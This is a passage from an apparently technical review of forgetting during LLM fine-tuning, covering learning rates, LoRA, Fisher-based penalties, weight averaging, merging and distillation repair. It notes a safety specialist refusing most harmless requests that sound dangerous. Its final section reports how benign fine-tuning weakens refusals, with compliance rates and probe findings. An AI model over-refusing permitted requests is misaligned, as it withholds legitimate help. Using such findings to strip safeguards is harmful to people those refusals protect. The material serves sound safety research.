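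In that case, the lost hesitation was an improvement. But the comparison is with GRPO rather than the original model, so it doesn't show how much hesitation SDPO removed. In Bansal and Sanghavi's medical experiment, the models that kept more of their "Wait"s also had the best medical scores, which suggests that some hesitation is useful. A trainer can check whether the trained model has become more accurate or only more confident by comparing it with the original on questions the original often gets wrong.

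## Learning rate, spare capacity and limits on weight change

Differences in learning rate made several of the comparisons above hard to interpret, including the one between SDPO and GRPO on four tasks in sequence. Lowering the rate is also the easiest way to reduce forgetting, because it needs no old data, teacher or reward. Other methods restrict weight changes more directly, by penalising them, limiting their form, or freezing some weights.

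### Lower rates and more steps

Marek and colleagues pretrained models of 6 million parameters on English until they reached the same loss, then fine-tuned them on Spanish at different learning rates, again to a fixed loss. The models trained at lower rates forgot less English, but the benefit levelled off as the rate fell. At low rates, the number of steps needed was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate, so a rate ten times lower needed about ten times as many steps.

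Replay made the low learning rate unnecessary. When Marek and colleagues mixed English text into the Spanish batches, the models could train at a high rate and reach the target much sooner, with little forgetting. A trainer with no replay data can still limit forgetting by using a low rate, but training will take more computing time.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found the same effect of the learning rate in four models of about a billion parameters, fine-tuned on conversations. Among models with the same training loss, those trained at higher rates did worse on six general tests. To find out why, Rofin and colleagues measured how single steps of different sizes changed one of the models. Its internal representations changed roughly in proportion to the step size, but each further increase in step size improved the loss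 by less.

Suppose a step of size s shifts the representations by s and lowers the loss by s − 0.25s². One step of size 1 then lowers the loss by 0.75 and shifts the representations by 1. A step of size 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.0975, so about 7.7 such steps lower it by the same 0.75, with a total shift of 0.77.

Models with equal training loss can perform differently on new examples. However, *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that smaller learning rates greatly reduced the decline in general abilities, while performance on the new task stayed comparable.

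### How much of SFT's forgetting comes from its settings

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that SFT looks worse than it is because researchers choose its settings for new-task accuracy alone. They repeated the tool-use experiment from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* with Qwen2.5-7B. A lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the tool-use score by 1.03 points, or about one of the test's 97 examples, but preserved 9.27 more points on the old tasks.

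Joshi and colleagues also retested Chen and colleagues' worst case, in which Llama 3.1 8B learned MMLU by SFT and lost 38.5 points elsewhere. With gentler settings, SFT matched GRPO's accuracy on MMLU and caused almost no forgetting. Chen and colleagues had tried lower learning rates without closing the gap to RL. Batch size may explain the disagreement, because halving it doubles the number of steps in each pass over the data, so the model has more updates in which to learn at a low rate. Joshi and colleagues also had to reconstruct some of the original settings, so the experiments may differ in other ways.

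Their main comparison is between SFT and demonstration-taught self-distillation. The table shows the largest new-task gain each method achieved within a limit on average forgetting, in percentage points:

| New task | Method | Gain, losing at most 2 points | Gain, losing at most 3 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| Chemistry | Self-distillation | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Tool use | SFT | 25.1 | 28.5 |
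| Tool use | Self-distillation | 27.1 | 28.5 |
| US bar exam | SFT | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| US bar exam | Self-distillation | 8.6 | 18.5 |

On chemistry and tool use, well-tuned SFT was about as good as self-distillation. On the bar exam, self-distillation learned far more if the trainer could accept a 3-point loss. It also worked over a wider range of learning rates, although it too caused severe forgetting at the highest rates.

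These results weaken the argument that SFT forgets mainly because its data are off-policy, but do not refute it. Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the learning rate and batch size in *RL's Razor* and still found a better trade-off for RL.

### Finding good settings in a few runs

Joshi and colleagues propose a short search:

1. Start with the smallest batch size and a learning rate in the middle of the range.
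2. If the average old-task score falls by more than 2 points, try lower rates. Otherwise, try higher ones. Halve the remaining range each time.
3. Take the run with the highest sum of new-task and old-task accuracy, and try the next larger batch size at the same rate. Stop if the sum does not improve.

In a test on completed runs, this procedure needed results from four settings instead of 21. It found the best setting for chemistry and tool use, but for the bar exam it chose one whose combined score was 2.7 points below that of the best setting.

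The search still requires old-task tests, but perhaps only a few. Joshi and colleagues used the chemistry task to pick three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests. On the other two tasks, these three tests led to the same settings as the full set of nine categories. They also checked whether the training loss or the size of the weight changes could replace old-task tests, but neither separated the harmful runs from the safe ones.

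Extra training did not fully make up for a low learning rate. Three passes over the data at a lower rate gave slightly larger gains than two passes at that rate, but smaller gains than two passes at a higher rate. When a new skill is hard to learn, some trade-off between learning it and preserving earlier behaviour may therefore remain.

A lower rate can even give a worse result on both counts. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports these scores for Qwen3-14B-Base after short training on reasoning examples:

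| Learning rate and passes | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | TruthfulQA (helpfulness) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 14.7 | 61.8 | 64.2 | 94.4 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵, one pass | 44.3 | 69.3 | 54.3 | 79.3 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵, one pass | 28.7 | 58.6 | 40.5 | 61.6 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵, two passes | 39.0 | 69.4 | 41.6 | 63.6 |

The models trained at the lower rate had made less progress on the new task, so they may have been at an earlier stage of training. Palit and colleagues saw recall of old facts collapse early in fine-tuning and then partly recover, and something similar may have happened here. Comparing the two rates at equal AIME scores, using several checkpoints from each run, would test this.

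### When a model has no room left

Even with good settings and replay, a model may be unable to learn something new without overwriting something old. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a transformer can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. A 6-million-parameter model could then store at most about 3 megabytes, however much text it is trained on.

They pretrained two models of this size, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, and fine-tuned both on Spanish with a KL penalty on self-generated text. The first model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other, and the KL penalty's weight λ determined the balance.

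Further experiments varied model size and the amount of pretraining separately. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot a great deal of English. With a strong penalty, the small or heavily pretrained models had not reached the target after 100 passes over the data. If every setting of the penalty strength λ leads to either heavy forgetting or failure to reach the target, a larger model may help.

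Large models probably have more spare capacity. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 1,900 per parameter, far below 17,000. But some small models have been trained on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter. Spare capacity alone also isn't enough to prevent forgetting. Joshi and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still forgot badly with poor settings, and in Marek and colleagues' experiments, replay reduced forgetting much more than using a larger model did.

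### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in OLMo-1B's pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned on the same conversations, the first was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on several standard tests. They call this *catastrophic overtraining*. They did not find it in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

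To study the cause, they pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to the models that had been pretrained longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. A lower rate could delay the damage, but it sometimes reduced performance on the new task.

Rofin and colleagues suggest that lowering the learning rate during pretraining contributes to this fragility, though limited capacity could also explain some of it. They measured *sharpness*, which here means how much a model's predictions change after small random changes to its weights. In two models trained at a constant learning rate before a final decay, sharpness stayed level until the decay, then rose steeply. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same time. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that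 this evidence is correlational.

Marek and colleagues found that among models of the same size and pretraining loss, those pretrained at higher learning rates forgot less, which supports the idea that the pretraining rate affects forgetting. But the rate at the end of pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero for all their small models, and those pretrained longer were still more fragile. A longer schedule also includes more steps at low rates, so the effects of longer training and learning-rate decay are hard to separate.

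A learning rate that worked for one model may be too high for its successor, even if the two models are the same size.

### Penalising changes to the weights

A squared penalty adds λ‖Δ‖² to the loss, where Δ is the change from the original weights. The farther a weight has moved, the harder the penalty pulls it back. Ordinary weight decay, by contrast, pulls weights towards zero.

Bansal and Sanghavi's experiment with OLMo-1B shows how much the strength of the penalty matters. Their main comparison used a λ of 0.001, but Bansal and Sanghavi also tried stronger penalties:

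| λ | Old-task average | GSM8K (new task) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| 0.001 | 27.3 | 28.4 |
| 0.01 | 27.8 | 18.6 |
| 0.1 | 27.5 | 6.9 |

The original model's old-task average was 29.5. A penalty a hundred times stronger than the one in the main comparison removed most of the new skill without a clear further benefit.

The plain penalty applies equally to every weight, although some weights affect the model's outputs far more than others. *Elastic weight consolidation*, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalises changes to those weights more heavily. Shenfeld and colleagues note in *RL's Razor* that this method can be understood as an approximation to minimising KL divergence.

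The derivation starts from the forward KL from the original model:

KL = average of [ln p_θ*(x) − ln p_θ*+Δ(x)], over texts x from the original model

For a small change Δ, the second logarithm is approximately:

ln p_θ*+Δ(x) ≈ ln p_θ*(x) + g · Δ + ½ Δᵀ S Δ

Here g is the gradient of ln p_θ*(x) and S is its matrix of second derivatives. Three steps simplify the average:

1. The two copies of ln p_θ*(x) cancel.
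2. The average of g is zero. The probabilities of all texts always add up to one, so small increases for some texts must be balanced by decreases for others.
3. Differentiating that sum a second time shows that the average of S is −F, where F is the average of g gᵀ.

This leaves:

KL ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

F is called the *Fisher information*. It has an entry for every pair of weights, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights, so elastic weight consolidation keeps only the diagonal. For weight i, the diagonal entry F_i is the average squared gradient, and the penalty becomes:

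penalty = λ × ½ × sum of F_i × Δ_i²

If a weight with F = 10 moves by 0.1 and another with F = 0.1 moves by 1, each changes the model's outputs by 0.05 nats (½ × 10 × 0.01 and ½ × 0.1 × 1). But a plain squared penalty would be 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second, a hundred times as large. For the same reason, the total size of a weight change is a poor guide to forgetting.

The same formula helps explain why fragile models need gentler training. Adding random noise with variance σ² to every weight produces an average KL of about ½σ² times the sum of all the F_i. This average KL is essentially what Rofin and colleagues measured as sharpness. If the sum doubles during pretraining, the same amount of noise produces about twice the average KL.

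### Estimating the Fisher information

A trainer without the original data can estimate F from text sampled from the original model, because the average in the formula is over that model's own outputs. The trainer computes the gradient for each text separately, squares it, and averages the squares. Averaging the gradients over a batch before squaring them would make the estimate much too small, because the gradients would mostly cancel out.

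As in replay, the samples have to cover the behaviour to be preserved. If they contain no refusals, weights that matter only for refusals will get low values of F, and fine-tuning can change them with almost no penalty.

Ignoring the off-diagonal entries introduces another error. Suppose a model's output depends only on the sum of two weights, each with F_i = 10. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves the output unchanged, yet the diagonal penalty is 0.1 nats. Raising both by 0.1 should give a penalty of 0.2 nats, but the diagonal penalty is still 0.1. The approximation also holds only near the original weights, and Su and Zhang's failed forecasts of forgetting show that fine-tuning can go far beyond the range where such local measurements are reliable.

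For an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per number, the original weights and the F_i together take about 32 gigabytes, twice as much as the frozen copy that a KL loss needs. KL on replay text directly measures what elastic weight consolidation approximates, so it seems the better choice if the trainer has enough compute for the extra forward passes.

### What LoRA restricts

LoRA limits the form of the weight change instead of penalising it. For a weight matrix W₀, the fine-tuned matrix is:

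W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two smaller trainable matrices, B and A, with a constant α setting the scale of the addition. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank r = 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original.

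LoRA's rank limits how many independent directions the weight change can have, but not how large the change can be. LoRA also has no mechanism for selecting which behaviour to keep, and Riemer and colleagues' Qwen models forgot a great deal when trained with LoRA alone.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) gave the method its reputation as a protection against forgetting. The experiments trained Llama 2 7B on code or mathematics, using either large amounts of raw text or sets of instructions. The old-task score is the average of three tests of commonsense and science:

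| New data | Old tasks after full fine-tuning | Old tasks after LoRA | LoRA rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code, raw text | 54.5 | 61.7 | 256 |
| Code, instructions | 41.4 | 50.9 | 64 |
| Mathematics, raw text | 61.3 | 61.6 | 256 |
| Mathematics, instructions | 55.9 | 56.7 | 256 |

LoRA clearly reduced forgetting on code, but at rank 256 it made almost no difference on mathematics. Lower ranks forgot less.

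Marek and colleagues found that their 205-million-parameter model learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning when they trained it on mathematical web text. In Bansal and Sanghavi's experiments, LoRA protected OLMo-1B well against forgetting, but not a reasoning model trained on medicine.

Raising the LoRA rank from 64 to 256 did not increase forgetting in OLMo-1B. The mathematics score rose from 13.0 to 20.2, and the old-task average rose slightly, from 27.7 to 28.2. Adding unconditional samples as replay to the rank-256 run raised the old-task average only to 28.9 and lowered the mathematics score to 11.8, so LoRA and replay did not combine well in that run.

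### New directions in the weights

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, offer an explanation for some of the disagreement. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple parts. Each part takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a number called a singular value, and writes the result along one direction in the output. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the largest existing parts. LoRA often added large parts, which the researchers call *intruder dimensions*, with directions unlike any in the original matrix.

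Shrinking intruder dimensions after training tests whether they cause forgetting. In a Llama 2 7B model trained on mathematics with rank 256, reducing the largest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Shrinking original dimensions of similar size made forgetting worse.

The number of intruder dimensions depended on the settings:

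- **Learning rate:** Higher rates produced more of them. In RoBERTa, a small model used for classification, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning at moderate rates and more at high ones.
- **Scale:** With α fixed at 8, they appeared at every rank, and models forgot much more than with α set to twice the rank. Accuracy on the new task was about the same.
- **Rank:** In Llama 2 7B, they were present up to rank 256 but had disappeared at rank 2,048 in the model trained on mathematics.
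- **Number of tasks:** When RoBERTa learned six tasks in turn, with each LoRA addition merged into the weights before the next task, the intruder dimensions accumulated. LoRA then forgot faster than full fine-tuning, and the lowest ranks forgot fastest.

LoRA can cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning when training on one task with well-chosen settings, but it can cause more at a high learning rate or over a sequence of tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest keeping separate LoRA weights for each task instead of merging them. That works if the trainer knows which task each request belongs to.

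This doesn't fully explain Marek and colleagues' result, because they trained on one task at a low learning rate of 10⁻⁵. They used that rate for every method and did not report the rank or α. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning, so a rate chosen for one can put the other at a disadvantage. Marek and colleagues also stopped each run when its validation loss began to rise, which may have given the slower method more steps during which forgetting could occur. A sweep over rates and ranks on the same model would show whether their result is general.

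### Freezing or selecting weights

A trainer can also freeze whole layers, or let an algorithm use gradients or other information to pick which weights to update. In the Fisher formula, freezing a weight is equivalent to putting an infinite penalty on changing it, while the trainable weights carry no penalty. Training only a few weights can therefore still do a lot of damage if those weights have large values of F.

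The best weights to train help with the new task and have little effect on old outputs. The weights with the largest gradients on the new task meet the first condition, but they may also be important for old tasks. A frozen layer's output can still change, because changes in earlier layers alter its input.

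## Restoring lost behaviour after training

A trainer may not discover that the model has lost earlier behaviour until the run is over, when lowering the learning rate or adding replay would mean starting again. If the original weights are still available, the trainer can average them with the fine-tuned weights, which requires no further training, or train the fine-tuned model a little further with the original model as its teacher.

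### Averaging the original and trained weights

Let θ* be the original weights, θ_new the trained weights and t a number between 0 and 1. The averaged model has the weights:

θ_t = (1 − t) × θ* + t × θ_new

Interpolating between the original and fine-tuned weights keeps a share t of every weight's change. With LoRA, this only requires multiplying the trained update by t. Trying another value of t only requires rerunning the tests, so a trainer can try several and plot old-task against new-task performance.

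Averaging would be useless if halving the change always halved both the forgetting and the learning. It can do better because losses often curve. The original model sits at the bottom of a bowl for prior behaviour, since forward KL from the original is zero there and rises in every direction that matters. The trained model sits near the bottom of another bowl for the new task. If both losses are quadratic along the line between the two models, then:

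forgetting at t = t² × forgetting at the end of training

new-task improvement still missing at t = (1 − t)² × total improvement

Halfway between the original and fine-tuned weights (t = 0.5), the model has a quarter of the fine-tuned model's forgetting and three-quarters of its improvement. At t = 0.7, it has about half of the forgetting and 91% of the improvement.

Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights only works if the loss stays low along the straight line between them. Suppose a tiny network's output is the product of two weights. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give an output of 1, but their average, (0, 0), gives 0. Two networks trained separately from scratch often have a barrier like this between them. Fine-tuning starts from the original model, so the loss often stays low between the two, but a long run or a high learning rate can move the weights so far that it doesn't.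 Averaging also can't help where the old and new behaviours are different answers to the same prompt.

Averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning became popular through image models. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues used it in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2022). Their averaged model did better than the fine-tuned one on unfamiliar kinds of images and kept the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the new task. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Yong Lin and colleagues studied the abilities that language models lose when developers train them on human preferences. Averaging gave the best trade-off among the methods they compared, and varying the proportion of old to new weights by layer improved it further.

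Later results on language models are less consistent. In Bansal and Sanghavi's medical experiment, the averaged model did better on medicine than either of the models that were averaged, and it recovered about half of the drop in AIME score. But averaging OLMo-1B after mathematics training prevented 54% of the forgetting and kept only 46% of the new skill, which is no better than giving up new skill in proportion to the forgetting prevented. One possible reason is that accuracy on long problems falls faster than the loss rises. If a solution has ten steps and the chance of getting each one right drops from 90% to 80%, the chance of a correct solution drops from 35% to 11%.

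Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights shrinks the useful and harmful parts of the weight change equally. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiment, shrinking only the intruder dimensions removed a third of the forgetting with almost no loss of performance on the new task, which suggests that a more selective repair can work better than averaging.

### Merging several trained models

Developers who train a model in stages, or train several specialists from one original, can merge more than two sets of weights. A plain average of five specialists keeps only a fifth of each one's change from the original, which may be too little to preserve any of their skills. TIES, a merging method from 2023, is meant to avoid this dilution. It keeps only the largest changes in each specialist, chooses a sign for each weight by a vote weighted by the size of the changes, and averages the changes that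 have that sign.

*Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* compares weight averaging and TIES merging with further training. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model learned logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following in that order, each from a specialist trained from the same original model. After learning them in sequence, the model averaged 42.9 on 14 tests. Averaging the specialists' weights gave 45.1, and merging them with TIES gave 52.3, which was higher than any of the trained models in the study.

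Conditions were unusually good for merging because each specialist's change was at most 0.5% of the size of the original weights. The average also obscures a serious weakness in safety. When the experimenters applied TIES one stage at a time, so that they never needed all the specialists at once, the merged model averaged 50.4 but gave a safe response to only 19.6% of one set of harmful requests.

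Whether merging or distillation works better is unsettled. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) reports that merging worked better, but another 2026 study, mostly of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, found that distillation from several teachers beat merging.

Repeated averaging can still let early abilities fade, because each new average reduces the share of earlier rounds. *GLiDE* (2026) describes a decision model trained in five short rounds, with an average after each one to help it keep earlier abilities. The latest round counts for half of the final weights, the one before it for a quarter, and so on, which leaves only about 3% for the first round.

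### Distilling from an earlier checkpoint

The second repair is on-policy distillation, with a frozen copy of the earlier model as the teacher and the trained model as the student. The student answers general prompts unrelated to the new task, and each update moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's by lowering the reverse KL. The frozen teacher gives the student a fixed target, which it lacks when it trains on its own samples alone.

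Thinking Machines tested the repair on its company assistant, a Qwen3-8B model it had fine-tuned on internal documents with replay. The repair used prompts from Tulu 3, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The knowledge score is the model's score on questions about the documents.

| Model | Knowledge | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% replay | 36% | 79% |
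| The same, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

The repair recovered four of the six points lost on IFEval. The knowledge score also rose, although this stage used no documents. The researchers describe this as transfer from chat ability to answering questions. If so, the model already held some facts that it could not express well in its answers.

The experiment is limited evidence for repair, because replay had already prevented most of the loss. Thinking Machines does not report repairing the model trained on documents alone, which had lost 40 points. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and neither the four-point recovery nor the remaining two-point gap is very certain.

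In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld and colleagues tested the repair on a harder case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after ordinary SFT with no replay. The original model averaged 65.5 on old tasks and scored 74.3 on IFEval.

| New task | New-task score, before → after repair | Old-task average, before → after | IFEval, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | 66.2 → 66.0 | 53.4 → 60.2 | 35.3 → 52.9 |
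| Tool use | 63.2 → 63.1 | 56.0 → 63.7 | 49.8 → 59.1 |
| Medicine | 35.5 → 35.6 | 60.2 → 62.6 | 56.6 → 67.6 |

The repair left the new skills almost intact, but it recovered only 45% to 81% of the average loss, and the repaired chemistry model was still 21 points below the original on IFEval. Gentler training might have made much of this repair unnecessary. When Joshi and colleagues tuned SFT for retention, their model gained about as much on chemistry and lost at most two points on old tasks, though they tested a different set.

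A repair may be incomplete partly because reverse KL does little to raise the probability of tokens the student almost never produces, so it is slow to restore a behaviour that has nearly disappeared. A short stage of SFT on the original model's own answers might make such a behaviour common enough for distillation to restore it fully.

Some lost abilities also return without training aimed at restoring them. *ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics, then web search, then online shopping, then instruction following. The shopping stage lowered its score on a search test from 45.2 to 14.6 and on MMLU from 79.2 to 67.3. After the instruction-following stage, which trained neither ability, the scores had risen to 33.5 and 79.5. To show that an earlier checkpoint is responsible for a recovery, an experiment therefore needs to compare distillation from that checkpoint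 with an equal amount of ordinary training on general prompts. Neither Thinking Machines nor Shenfeld and colleagues report such a comparison.

### Protecting the new skill during the repair

Restoring lost behaviour can undo some of what the model has just learned, especially if the general prompts used for the repair resemble the new task. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) describes this conflict between recovering old behaviour and preserving new learning. CaMOPD's developers attribute it to teachers whose gradients oppose each other. Their method uses two frozen teachers, the original model for general prompts and the specialised model for new-task prompts, and alternates three general training steps with one specialised step.

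A model trained in several stages can have a teacher for each stage. In the five-domain experiment above, the experimenters saved a snapshot after every stage and ended with a 35-step recovery stage, in which the teacher for each domain's prompts was the snapshot saved just after the model learned that domain. They also tried to prevent the loss by using old prompts during every stage, with the previous stage's model as the teacher.

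| Training | Average of 14 tests | Steps | Hours | Earlier models needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In sequence, no protection | 42.9 | 104 | 3.4 | None |
| In sequence, then recovery | 48.6 | 139 | 4.5 | Every snapshot |
| In sequence, with replay in every stage | 49.0 | 174 | 5.8 | The previous one |
| All domains at once | 49.0 | 208 | 6.8 | Every specialist |

Recovery worked about as well as prevention and took less time. Making it twice as long did not help. Recovery lowered the score on the newest domain by about one point. Its benefit was smaller when the model had lost less, falling from a gain of 5.8 points after unprotected training to 0.3 points after the most thorough replay.

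The gain from recovery depends heavily on how the tests count refusals, because recovery restores an earlier checkpoint's faults along with its abilities. The safety specialist answered only about 25% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The model answered 95% of them after unprotected training but only 16% to 27% after recovery. When refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones count equally, recovery's advantage over unprotected training shrinks from 5.8 points to 1.1.

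### What developers do

Several developers now include distillation in their staged training, though only some use it to restore lost behaviour. *GLM-5* is the clearest case. Its last stage uses the final checkpoints of earlier SFT and RL stages as teachers, with prompts from the teachers' RL training sets. The model needs to generate only one answer per prompt, because the teacher scores each token and there is no need to estimate an average over a group of answers.

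More often, developers train specialists separately and then combine them. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 replaced a mixed RL stage with distillation from several experts, using their probabilities over the full vocabulary. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distillation from twelve specialists, with each prompt going to one of them and no other training objective. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra has more than ten, and the RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* adds that NVIDIA ran the process twice with refreshed teachers. Nemotron 3 Ultra and MiMo-V2-Flash directly protect earlier behaviour by also using the student from before this stage as a teacher, which in Nemotron's case covers areas that have no specialist. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1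 instead combines its specialists by SFT on their written answers.

The published results mostly cover the skills the teachers were chosen for. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports that the student matched or exceeded its strongest teacher in most domains, including competition mathematics and coding. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* points out that neither the GLM-5 nor the DeepSeek-V4 report compares distilling after a sequence of stages with distilling from all the specialists at once, so neither shows which makes better use of a training budget.

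Good scores on the teachers' own subjects can also hide forgetting elsewhere. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* tested Qwen3-8B students taught by mathematics specialists. With one teacher each, the students reached 97% of the teachers' scores on the easier tests but fell 10.8% below the original model on competition problems. The specialists had forgotten even more, so their students may have inherited the loss. But students taught by Qwen3-32B, which was better than the original model on those problems, still scored 3.7% below the original. Combining a capable teacher with broader prompts removed the loss. A developer who distils only on the specialists' training prompts may therefore need harder and more varied tests to notice what the model has lost.

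### When to repair instead of prevent

Repair makes the most sense when nobody could have planned for the loss. A user may report a missing ability months after the run, or a trainer may inherit someone else's fine-tuned model without its training data. Averaging and distillation both remain possible if the original weights are public. Averaging is worth trying first because it takes minutes and is easy to abandon. Distillation can then target whatever is still missing. *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (2026) follows this order, merging specialist models first and then using automatic checks to decide how strongly to distil from each one.

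Over many stages, repair can also take fewer steps than repeated replay. With seven replay steps for each earlier domain in each new stage, as in the five-domain experiment, 15 stages would require 735 replay steps. A single recovery stage at the end would require 105, but it would also require all 15 snapshots, and the model would remain damaged until then. This damage matters if users rely on the intermediate versions, or if a later stage needs an ability that an earlier one destroyed.

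For a single planned run, preventing the loss is usually better than repairing it afterwards. Shenfeld and colleagues' results show how much behaviour can still be missing after a repair. A trainer who has kept the original model for repairs can instead use it to generate replay data.

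## Keeping refusals, safety training and character

A model can lose its refusals, values or manner while its scores on mathematics and general knowledge stay the same. These behaviours appear only on certain prompts, which are often missing from replay data, and they may have been learned from little training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises research suggesting that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and a small share of the weights, and that further training quickly moves a model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

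### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers that received the most harmful rating.

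| Model | Training data | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |

Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than other refusals, so a large loss in one category may not show in the overall refusal rate. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. The small batches that Joshi and colleagues recommend for retention therefore need a low learning rate.

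Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, mostly with LoRA on 1,600 harmless examples. In 84 of them, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

The effect on refusals depended heavily on the kind of training data. Among the LoRA runs on the seven main models, Alpaca weakened refusals by this standard in all 21, Dolly in 18 and a set of coding instructions in 15. School mathematics (GSM8K) and medical exam questions usually changed compliance by only a few points, but GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. Runs that differed only in their random seed ended up as much as 26 points apart, so a good safety result from one run doesn't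 guarantee the same from another.

Training on task data can also weaken safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened safety in two models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That model kept its refusals after GSM8K training in Cao and colleagues' experiments, but their runs lasted only 200 steps, which may explain some of the difference. Yang and colleagues also saw refusals weaken after GSM8K training, in an older Llama model. *RefusalGuard* proposes protecting the internal directions involved in refusal during training, and reports that this preserved safety much better with little loss in mathematics performance.

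### The model still recognises harm

A model that stops refusing may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but refuse less. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers that take a model's internal values as input) to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions.

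At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The change appeared a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template, just before the model's answer. At that point, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% in the other models. The requests a model went on to comply with had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

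This again looks like suppression rather than erasure. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the route from the model's internal representations to a refusal, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose and to recover. But a probe can show only that information is present, not that the model uses it, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. The probes also worked less well on requests from unfamiliar sources. In models with weakened refusals, they kept a median of 84% of their separation at the end of those requests.

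Stopping early may not help much. In the runs that weakened refusals, compliance rose by 22 points over 200 steps, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 steps.

### Replaying safety examples

One remedy is to mix harmful requests, paired with refusals, into the new data. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca. The rate of most-harmful answers fell from 31.8% without safety examples to 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. Using 1,000 examples was no better than using 250, and the rate stayed far above the original model's 5.5%. Qi and colleagues suggest that SFT on refusals may not match the original model's RL from human feedback.

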